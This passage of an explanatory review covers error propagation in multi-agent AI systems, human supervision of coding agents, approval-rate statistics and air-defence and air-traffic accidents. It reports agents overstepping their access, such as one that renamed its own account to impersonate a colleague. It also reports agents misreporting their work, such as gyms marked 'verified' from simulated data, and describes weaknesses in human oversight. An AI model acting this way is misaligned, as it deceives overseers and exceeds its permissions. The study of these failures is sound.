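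### Shared inputs and the shape of the network

Whether an error reaches the final answer also depends on how many agents start from it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six arrangements of agents, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy, on questions that required combining several documents. They used three Qwen models of different sizes.

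When the researchers put a factual error into the input that all agents shared, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model started with the highest accuracy but still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong. Other agents can compensate for one agent's bad information but not for bad information they all have, which is also the problem when checkers all consult the same outdated record.

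Yu and colleagues then asked whether they could predict such damage by measuring the agents one at a time. They ran each question twice, with and without an error, and had another model score how much each agent's input and output changed. From these scores they estimated how errors from different sources combine in each agent's input and how much of the combined error appears in its output.

A simplified example shows how the prediction works. Suppose two research agents each pass on 60% of any error they receive. A writing agent gives their reports equal weight and passes on 90% of the error in the combination. If both researchers read the same faulty document, the final answer contains

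0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.54

of the original error. If only one of them reads it, the figure is 0.27. The real method does this for four kinds of error at once, because a factual error in one agent's input may come out of another as an irrelevant answer.

The method ranked the experimental conditions well. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, which is 1 if the order is identical, averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate that skipped the individual agents. The method was much less useful for predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct estimate. It also needs the size of the original error as an input. A designer could therefore use it to choose between two arrangements of agents, but not to find out that today's floor map is wrong.

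### Failed runs traced back to their origin

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked backward from failures to find where they began. They illustrated the approach with the log of an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located, then copy it and start a server.

1. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking for Alex in the directory, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner".
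2. It sent its question to a different colleague, with a greeting to Alex.
3. Its later actions then depended on the false belief that it had asked Alex.
4. For 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply.
5. The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had copied nothing, and its account still had the wrong name.

A supervisor who saw only the reports would have had little reason to worry, since waiting for a colleague is normal. Two of the agent's observations contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent did not use them. After the run, anyone who looked up Alex Turner could still have found the wrong account, and restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have changed the name back.

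For the main study, Wang and colleagues analysed 95 other failed runs from logs that earlier researchers had published. In each run, they recorded the first error that led to the failure and every hop, or point where the run reused the resulting false information. The median run had five hops. Most of the errors occurred early. In the runs where the researchers could measure the error's position, the median was 18% of the way through. Other steps had usually built on the error by the time the failure became visible.

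In 68 of the runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs. They never mentioned it in 41, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Evidence against the error was especially common in Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. It was present in 90% of the 29 runs. Wang and colleagues describe this evidence as unused, but the table behind the figure records only whether it was present. In 55% of these runs, a content filter at the model's provider cut off the orchestrator and the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written, so not all of these failures can be blamed on agents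 overlooking the evidence.

A language model, Anthropic's Claude, did the classification, and the researchers have no figures on how often people would agree with it. In 59% of the runs where they could compare the two, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the decisive mistake marked by human annotators. The first error can come before the decisive one, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean Claude was wrong, but the classification percentages are still estimates.

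### Mistaken instructions and corrections

The same logs include ten runs of a system called CaptainAgent in which a manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the user's task, and the agents that did the work never saw the real question. Across all 95 runs, Wang and colleagues counted 12 in which an agent failed to ask for clarification. Half of these began with a faulty hand-over of this kind.

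An agent has little reason to ask for clarification when a wrong instruction is clear. If it is told to compare prices in Boston, it has no reason to suspect that the user wrote "Austin". Giving every agent the user's original request would expose the error, as long as that request was right. The agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains had the original request, which may have helped them correct each other.

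In 29 of the failed runs, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem, and in 14 others an agent expressed doubt but nobody followed it up. No response fully removed the false information, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the orchestrator noticed that the agents were repeating themselves and made a new plan, but it kept the belief that had caused the trouble, and the agents then got stuck in a slightly different way.

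These figures exaggerate how badly agents handle corrections, because the sample contains only failed runs and leaves out those in which an agent noticed an error, dropped the false belief and finished the task. Even in some of the failed runs, the agents had repaired an earlier mistake. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, the next model corrected more than a third of claims without anyone pointing out the errors.

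None of the four studies gave an agent an order from a genuine superior along with a newer record that contradicted it. Doing so would be the most direct test of how an agent handles a misinformed order. A good version would vary the rank of the person giving the order and the age of the record. It would also include cases in which the order was right and the record was wrong, because otherwise an agent that always followed the record would score well.

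### Planted errors and ageing models

Xie and Yu and their colleagues planted the errors, so their results show how far errors spread but not how often they occur. An outdated notice reaching every agent is a minor problem if it happens once in a million tasks but a serious one if it happens every day. Jamshidi and Wang and their colleagues studied errors that arose naturally, but only in short factual texts and in runs already known to have failed.

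The tasks were also safer than real work. They mostly involved answering questions, solving mathematics problems, analysing data and programming in closed test environments. None of the 95 failed runs changed a system that other people used. Real companies may have stricter permissions and better records than a benchmark, or more outdated documents and more people who assume that somebody else checked.

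Models change within months, and several in these studies were already old in 2026. One of the three Qwen models dates from 2024, and most of the logs that Wang and colleagues analysed come from a collection published in 2025. Newer models may be better at spotting contradictions in a long context, but this doesn't help when false information contradicts nothing else the agent sees. The losses of the largest Qwen model also suggest that a more capable agent can still depend heavily on what it is told.

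### Where to put a check

A check can happen where information enters, when one agent hands over to another, or just before an action. No study compared all three directly, but together the studies give some idea of what each can do.

Checking information at its source is most justified when many agents share it. An error in a shared document lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points, compared with 2 to 4 points for an error in one agent's private input, and either takes one check to address. For the same reason, it makes sense to check what a manager receives before checking what the workers receive. Wang and colleagues judged that a task contract, a written statement of the goal, limits and permissions fixed at the start, would have addressed the error in 67% of their failed runs. They based this estimate on the logs, not on rerunning the agents with a contract.

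Early checks also leave less work to undo. Xie and colleagues found that a correction at step 2 came after an average of one round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds for a correction at step 6. This difference is almost inevitable given how they measured it, and it does not show whether the later corrections worked.

Xie and colleagues tested a layer of software that checks hand-overs between agents. It intercepts each message, splits it into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It lets matching claims through and returns contradictory ones to the sender for rewriting. Depending on the setting, it labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against outside evidence. The table shows average results for three frameworks, with both plain and authoritative false messages. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and serve here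 as a measure of computation.

| Safeguard | Final product free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Layer that only labels uncertain claims | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Layer that verifies those from influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Layer that verifies all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
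| Screening of whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |

Some results were weaker than the averages. In one framework, the layer kept the final product clean in only 58% to 77% of runs for some settings and authoritative messages. Counting the errors that a safeguard stops isn't enough, because the safeguards in the last two rows usually stopped the work as well.

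Blocking false claims was essential. When the researchers let the layer detect false claims but not block them, only 3% of final products were clean, compared with 2% with no protection. This version also used more tokens than any other in that comparison. A warning that leaves the false claim in the context has much the same result as the ignored doubts in the failed runs.

The layer blocks anything that contradicts a claim it has confirmed, so it can block correct updates once that claim is out of date. If it confirmed at 9:58 that aisle 7 was empty, it would treat a correct message at 10:00 that a technician had gone in as an error. To avoid this, confirmed claims would need to expire after a set time or be replaceable by new observations.

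The evidence is thinnest for checks just before an action. Wang and colleagues judged that comparing an agent's beliefs with its surroundings before it acted would have reached the error in 43% of runs. An independent reviewer reading the evidence the agents had not used would have reached it in 74%, the most of any safeguard they considered. Because these runs changed nothing outside the test environment, they provide little evidence about payments, deletions or other acts that are hard to reverse.

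The main argument for a late check is that the situation can change after an order is approved. In the earlier example, a database came into use after a supervisor had approved its deletion. A source check at the time of approval would have found nothing wrong, and a hand-over check that compared the message with the approval would also have passed.

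## Records of supervision and checking in daily work

In an experiment, researchers know how many errors they planted and can count how many of them participants caught. Records of ordinary work show experienced staff handling real stakes, but they usually include only what somebody noticed. A company can look up how often its employees rejected an AI agent's requests, but not how often they should have. Air traffic control has better data, because anyone can replay the radio tapes and hear both the errors controllers corrected and the ones they missed.

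### Developers and their software agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents that write software. Twelve of the developers used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

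The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer said his most important asset was a file of standing instructions that explained the project to the agent, and that he was constantly improving it. Such a file is a link in the oversight chain. If nobody maintains it, the agent starts every task with outdated information, whatever the developer asks for.

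Few of the developers watched the agent while it worked. They tended to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer found that an agent given the right information halfway through did not get back on track, so she stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. A channel for updating an agent mid-task may therefore be less useful than it looks.

Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished work. How carefully developers did this depended on what they were building. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would rely on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code themselves. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent a long time working out how the code set it. When an agent fixed one problem, developers felt they had to review everything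 again in case it had changed something else.

To cope, they used four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests leave out a requirement |
| Skim the code, summaries and explanations for anything odd | The error looks normal |
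| Trust the agent in an unfamiliar area | The developer cannot recognise a mistake |

In the fourth situation, one developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right if both read the same outdated document.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can review everything an agent produces. Interviews cannot measure how often a shortcut lets an error through, but the experiment with silent defects in the previous sections suggests that the second shortcut often does. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so leaving them unwatched was less risky. People who leave an agent running for hours may need to supervise it differently.

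### Agents in business use

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, looked at a wider range of work, including finance, healthcare and customer service. They surveyed people who build agents and analysed answers about 86 systems in regular use or pilot trials. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 systems.

Of the 60 systems with an answer on this question, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Many teams also restricted what an agent could access or change. One agent that investigated technical failures could write a report for engineers but could not change the live system. Such restrictions work even when the supervisor doesn't notice a problem, so they protect against misinformed orders as well as agents' mistakes.

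The study also reports that 74% of systems depend primarily on human evaluation, but this figure comes from only 31 answers to a question that allowed several choices. Human checking was the most common method, ahead of a second AI model that judges the output (52%) and fixed rules (42%), but not necessarily the main method in each system that used it.

All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. The judge sent outputs to experts when its confidence was low, and some teams also had experts check a random sample of the high-confidence outputs. Without that sample, a team cannot find out how many errors the judge accepts with high confidence. Other feedback can be very slow. The team behind an agent for insurance approvals learned about mistakes only through later financial losses or delays for patients.

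The number of steps does not show what the person did at each pause. Ten steps could mean reading ten files or deleting ten databases, and the person could study the result or just click "continue". The respondents came largely from the researchers' networks and from events and courses connected with the University of California, Berkeley. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for all agents. The data are from 2025, and agents can now work longer without help.

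### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) presents much larger records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. During the period covered, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

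More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. In the terms used earlier, this is a move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

That is plausible, but the figures would look similar if experienced users were no more attentive than before. Someone who has turned off permission prompts has none to reject and can object only by interrupting the agent. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who disliked or distrusted the agent will often have stopped using it.

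People interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or correct it in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Interruptions of the first kind served as an update channel. The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not have asked at the right moments.

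In data from companies that build their own products on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and could not see whether the companies' staff reviewed the results later.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports, using figures from that summer, that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about running commands.

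### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate can result from an agent that rarely proposes anything harmful or from an inattentive supervisor. The table gives three invented cases with 1,000 requests each. The attentive supervisor rejects 90% of harmful requests and the inattentive one rejects 10%. Both also reject some sound requests, for example because they have changed their minds about the task.

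| Case | Harmful requests | Harmful, rejected | Sound, rejected | Approval rate | Harmful, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, attentive supervisor | 10 | 9 | 21 | 97% | 1 |
| Good agent, inattentive supervisor | 10 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 9 |
| Poor agent, inattentive supervisor | 100 | 10 | 20 | 97% | 90 |

The approval rate is the same in the first three combinations, although the number of harmful actions that go ahead varies from 1 to 90. That rate rules out only the fourth combination, a poor agent with an attentive supervisor, because the supervisor would have rejected at least 90 requests and approved no more than 91%.

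Telling the other three apart requires knowing which requests were harmful. In a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the agent in a test environment, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

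If users at work also caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and if every rejection (3% of requests) were a caught danger, then roughly 22% of all requests (0.03/0.136) would have to be dangerous. That is hard to believe of a product in wide daily use, so most rejections are probably corrections or changes of mind. Users also reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans with some care, but they may reject a plan because they want a different one, without having found an error in it.

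The testers may have been less careful than people whose own files are at risk. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless the dangerous command's position was random, some of the fall could reflect who was still clicking by then.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why an automated check would replace most of the prompts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, is nevertheless convinced that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not lead to safe behaviour. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm, as many of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study do.

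### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They point to the approval fatigue described earlier and to a loss of skill. People who hand their work to an agent get less practice at it, so they become less able to judge whether the agent has done it well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine handles routine cases, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case the machine cannot handle.

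The third part is a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent, a careless approval counts as much as a careful one. The agent may then start to write confident, easily skimmed summaries because these get approved, and such summaries encourage more careless approvals.

The usage data support these three claims to very different degrees. The testers' results are good evidence that people catch few dangerous commands, and weaker evidence that they catch fewer as a session goes on. The developers' difficulty with code they had not written is relevant to loss of skill, but it could come from unfamiliarity. It is also not independent confirmation, because Mitchell and colleagues already rely on those interviews and Samir Passi is an author of both papers. None of the usage data tests the feedback loop, which the paper presents as a possibility.

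Some of the records suggest the opposite. Experienced users interrupt more often, and the developers had learned to put effort into plans and limits because reviewing everything afterwards was impractical. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled in the same period, so people may have intervened less because there was less to correct, rather than because oversight declined.

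Mitchell and colleagues argue that people won't adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs someone to authorise its actions and keep track of a plan while it is under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The records do show people adapting within months. They check fewer individual actions and intervene at other points, but nobody has measured whether they catch more errors that way.

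A better test would give the same developers planted errors before and after six months of heavy agent use, and compare them with developers who still write most of their own code. Some of this data could come from planting known errors in real work, as suggested earlier. Mitchell and colleagues would use the errors a supervisor misses to decide when that supervisor needs a break or retraining. They admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to score well on the measure without supervising any better.

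The other remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and a rule that the person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval. These could keep a supervisor alert and competent, but they would not correct a false map. Another proposal addresses that problem more directly: at high-stakes moments, the system would prompt the supervisor to state the assumption behind the approval. A supervisor who answers "that aisle 7 is empty" at least knows which fact to check.

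### Read-back in air traffic control

When a controller tells a pilot to climb to 12,000 feet, the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes, a check called read-back. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers 47 hours of tape from eight US centres that handle aircraft between airports. A former controller and three pilots went through the recordings.

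The tapes contained 3,576 clearances, which are instructions such as a new altitude, heading or radio frequency. Pilots made errors in 27 read-backs, or 0.8% of clearances. Controllers failed to notice three of the errors, or about one per 1,200 clearances.

Controllers therefore caught 89% of the errors, a far higher share than most people caught in the experiments with automated aids and coding agents. Their task was also easier, because they knew exactly what they had said, heard it back within seconds and had only a few words to compare, whereas a supervisor who reviews an agent's code has no exact text to check it against.

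The 89% rests on so few errors that the true share controllers miss could be anywhere from about 2% to 29%, even if the tapes were typical. Cardosi also cites a study by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold of 42 hours of tape from approach control, which guides aircraft near airports. The study found a similar rate of read-back errors, but controllers corrected only half of them.

Clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors, so Cardosi suggests that two short messages may work better than one long one. Controllers were less reliable at noticing who had answered, which matters because a correct repetition is of little use if it comes from the wrong aircraft. In 29 cases the pilot replied with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and only 39% of these discrepancies were corrected. Some pilots replied only "roger",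 which gave the controller nothing to compare with the instruction.

Read-back errors are much more prominent in reports of things that went wrong. AIN (2008), an aviation news service, summarises an analysis of 256 reports of errors in US control towers. Read-back contributed to 30% of the errors, "aircraft observation" to 60%, and a controller forgetting something to 27%. A report could list several factors. AOPA's *Mistakes and mitigations* describes a study of 187 cases in which private and other non-airline flights failed to keep to an assigned altitude. Miscommunication or a read-back error was present in 27 of them. But most of the failures in both collections did not involve a faulty read-back.

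Read-back can confirm that the pilot heard the order correctly, but not that the order is based on true facts. Suppose a controller forgets that a maintenance vehicle is on the runway and clears an aircraft to land. The pilot repeats the clearance word for word, and the controller hears what he expected. This makes both of them more confident in the clearance, even though neither has looked at the runway.

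Hearing an order read back may help a controller notice a slip of the tongue, but it helps less when the controller is misinformed and not at all when he gives no order. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) summarises an earlier analysis of aircraft that lost radio contact in the Kansas City area. Where reports gave a cause, the controller had failed to issue a frequency change in 22% of cases and had issued the wrong frequency in 14%. Pilot errors, such as misunderstanding or misdialling a frequency, accounted for 13%. These reports may not be representative, but they suggest that controllers make mistakes in giving orders at least as often as pilots make mistakes in receiving them.

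Sending clearances as text has the same limit. Lennertz and colleagues expect text messages to eliminate mishearing and to stop pilots from accepting an instruction meant for another aircraft. A pilot can also reread a text instead of relying on memory. However, a controller can still send the wrong clearance, or send the right one to the wrong aircraft, and the pilot will receive it exactly as sent.

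### Double-checking a drug dose

When a second nurse checks a dose, the result depends on what she knows beforehand. In an independent double-check, she works out the dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer, and the two then compare results. In a primed check, the first nurse tells her the answer and asks her to confirm it. Primed checks are quicker, but she is more likely to look for reasons the answer is right. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors of AI agents also check independently, by recording their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

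Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a child whose recorded weight is 20 kilograms. The dose is 300 milligrams, or 6 millilitres of a liquid that contains 50 milligrams per millilitre. If the first nurse miscalculates and draws up 8 millilitres, a second nurse who calculates the dose herself will get 6 and they will find the mistake, but she may well agree if she is only asked, "8 millilitres, is that right?"

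Suppose both nurses calculate correctly but the chart is wrong, because someone weighed the child in pounds and recorded the number as kilograms. The child weighs about 9 kilograms and needs 2.7 millilitres. Both nurses independently calculate 6 millilitres, more than twice the correct dose. A hospital would call this an independent double-check, even though both nurses relied on the same chart as the doctor. Only weighing the child again would reveal the error.

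## Accidents in air defence and air traffic control

After a fatal accident, investigators can use recordings and interviews to work out who knew what at each moment. Surveys and usage logs seldom give that much detail about a single order. Official reports on accidents in 1988, 2002 and 2003 trace how a false or incomplete belief led to a fatal order or missile launch. The belief entered the oversight chain at a different place in each accident.

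### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's reports with the flight recorded on data tapes by the ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and displays. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings, along with comments from General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

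The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. US ships had standing instructions to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", and the crew did so. One operator checked the airline timetable, but it was little help because the flight had left 27 minutes late.

He also checked the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers radio queries with an identifying code. But he left his equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The equipment picked up a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground, and he announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

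| Time (UTC) | What Aegis recorded | What people reported or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away, with a code that any aircraft can send | The crew labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | Climbing through about 6,000 feet with the same code | The operator announces an F-14, and a colleague puts that label on the large screen |
| 06:51 | Climbing through 7,000 feet | Vincennes reports an F-14 to the task force commander, who agrees to an attack if the ship warns the aircraft first |
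| 06:53:45 | Above 11,000 feet, about 15 miles away | Altitude reports to the captain are correct up to about this point |
| Next 20 seconds | Climbing past 12,000 feet | A petty officer reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Still climbing | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | The first missile hits |

The petty officer's own screen showed the aircraft climbing, and the investigators never fully explained why he reported otherwise. He may have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested that, under stress, he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected.

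The captain, Will Rogers, was occupied with the gunboats, and his large screens did not show altitude. He relied on an air-warfare adviser beside him, whose console displayed the correct altitude. The adviser passed on the petty officer's report without looking at the console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but it is unclear whether they concluded this independently.

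Some people recognised that the aircraft might be an airliner. At 06:51 an officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members took the aircraft for an Iranian airliner. Their captain noted that it was at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Sides was by then under Rogers's tactical command, but the investigation's timeline shows no message passing this judgement to him. The task force commander's approval was not an independent check, because he had only the report from Vincennes and no time to verify it.

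Some of the radio warnings used the same false label and addressed an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot had no reason to answer them. Others went out on the civil distress frequency, which the pilots were probably too busy to monitor during the climb. Rogers then took the pilots' silence as a sign of hostility.

The three senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone, and Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one piece of information was decisive, since a climbing aircraft at that distance could still have attacked. He also noted that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile". That is a strong argument against blaming everything on the petty officer, but it also shows how much the standing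 instruction contributed, because the crew had to treat the aircraft as hostile until they had evidence that it wasn't.

After the engagement, the Vincennes crew still wrongly told their superiors that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. One crew member remembered seeing that figure, and investigators matched it to the wreckage, which fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal air corridor, but all three claims were wrong.

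Crowe later recommended that a senior officer confirm important reports, particularly any that change just as the captain is about to fire. He also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and to give Aegis operators psychological tests.

### The Patriot shootdowns

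In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the error began in the machine, whereas on Vincennes people distorted the machine's correct data. The machine was Patriot, a ground-based system that detects incoming missiles and fires interceptors at them. In March and April, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter in separate incidents, killing three crew members.

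The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot had classified one of the aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. In a further incident a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its crew believed to be an enemy missile site. The Board identified three shortfalls:

- **Identification.** The military transponder system that should have marked aircraft as friendly performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.
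- **Shared information.** Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships could not reliably combine their data. A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that link was weak.
- **Operation.** The system worked largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust its software.

Automatic operation makes sense in a heavy missile attack, which leaves little time for discussion. In the Iraq war, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It shot down two of those aircraft, an error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties. But two of the 11 missiles and aircraft it engaged, or 18%, were friendly. An operator who knew only that the software was very rarely wrong about any given aircraft would have trusted its alarms far too much.

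SpaceNews summarised the Board's view as that Patriot had too much autonomy. The Board recommended more operator control, but the other two shortfalls limit what that can achieve. The crew had the authority to stop a launch, but could be as dependent on one incorrect display as the warehouse supervisor was. More control helps if the operator also has a working transponder check, a track from another radar or a plan of where friendly aircraft will fly. The Board recommended safe return corridors to provide such a plan.

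Tests also have to include aircraft that a battery should not shoot. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, later called for simulations with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A trial with only missiles as targets would measure how many of them Patriot hits, but it would not test for the error that killed the three crew members.

The Board cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. Its full report is secret, and the public summary does not reconstruct either shootdown second by second the way Fogarty's investigation did for Iran Air 655.

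### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from cockpit recordings, radar data and radio tapes.

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. One controller was handling the traffic while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. It first issues a traffic alert, which draws the crew's attention to another aircraft. If the danger increases, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the crew to climb or descend.

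- **21:34:42.** TCAS alerts both crews to traffic.
- **21:34:49.** The controller, who has noticed the conflict late, tells the Tupolev to descend quickly. His message takes almost eight seconds.
- **21:34:56.** TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev is already starting down, and the Boeing's crew follows its own advisory.
- **21:34:59.** The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS is calling for a climb. The captain replies, "He is guiding us down."
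- **21:35:02.** The pilot flying the Tupolev pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper.
- **21:35:03.** The controller repeats his order and reports traffic to the right. The Boeing is on the left. Two seconds later the pilot pushes the nose down again.
- **21:35:19.** The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich.
- **21:35:32.** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet.

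The controller's order for the Tupolev to descend would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below the altitude they had shared when they collided. But TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend too, before the controller had finished speaking. His information was then out of date, and the only update came by radio 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction and 16 seconds after he had repeated his order.

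The Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction over the correct one from TCAS, so automation bias cannot explain their choice. They had both instructions and discussed the conflict, but the rules did not make clear which to obey. The BFU found the international, national and company procedures for TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. As FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* explains, ambiguity in the international regulations had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret them differently.

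### Why the automatic advisory has priority

Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. In its analysis of the accident, the BFU argued that the only acceptable procedure was to comply at once and then tell the controller. A crew that first discusses the advisory or checks it against other instruments may use up the time it needs to avoid a collision.

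The rule works partly because TCAS has a very narrow task. It only has to work out how to keep two aircraft apart vertically for the next few seconds, not who is hostile or where an aircraft should be going. Its mistakes usually lead to an unnecessary climb or descent, which the crew can reverse, unlike a mistaken missile launch.

TCAS also gets its information directly from the other aircraft, measuring the distance to it and receiving its altitude without a controller or radar centre in between. An anonymous controller, writing as Don't Look Now (2004) on a pilots' forum, said that the altitude on the controller's screen was several seconds behind the aircraft's actual movement, and that TCAS data was faster and more accurate. But TCAS depends on the other aircraft having a working transponder that reports the correct altitude.

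The most distinctive reason is that the two systems coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, describes the advisories at Überlingen as coordinated in this way. This coordination makes it dangerous for crews to follow the rule only some of the time. If each crew follows its advisory 90% of the time, independently of the other, both follow it in only 81% of encounters (0.9 × 0.9). In most of the rest, one crew manoeuvres on the assumption that the other will cooperate. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew correctly followed their advisory, and doing so took them into the path of the Tupolev.

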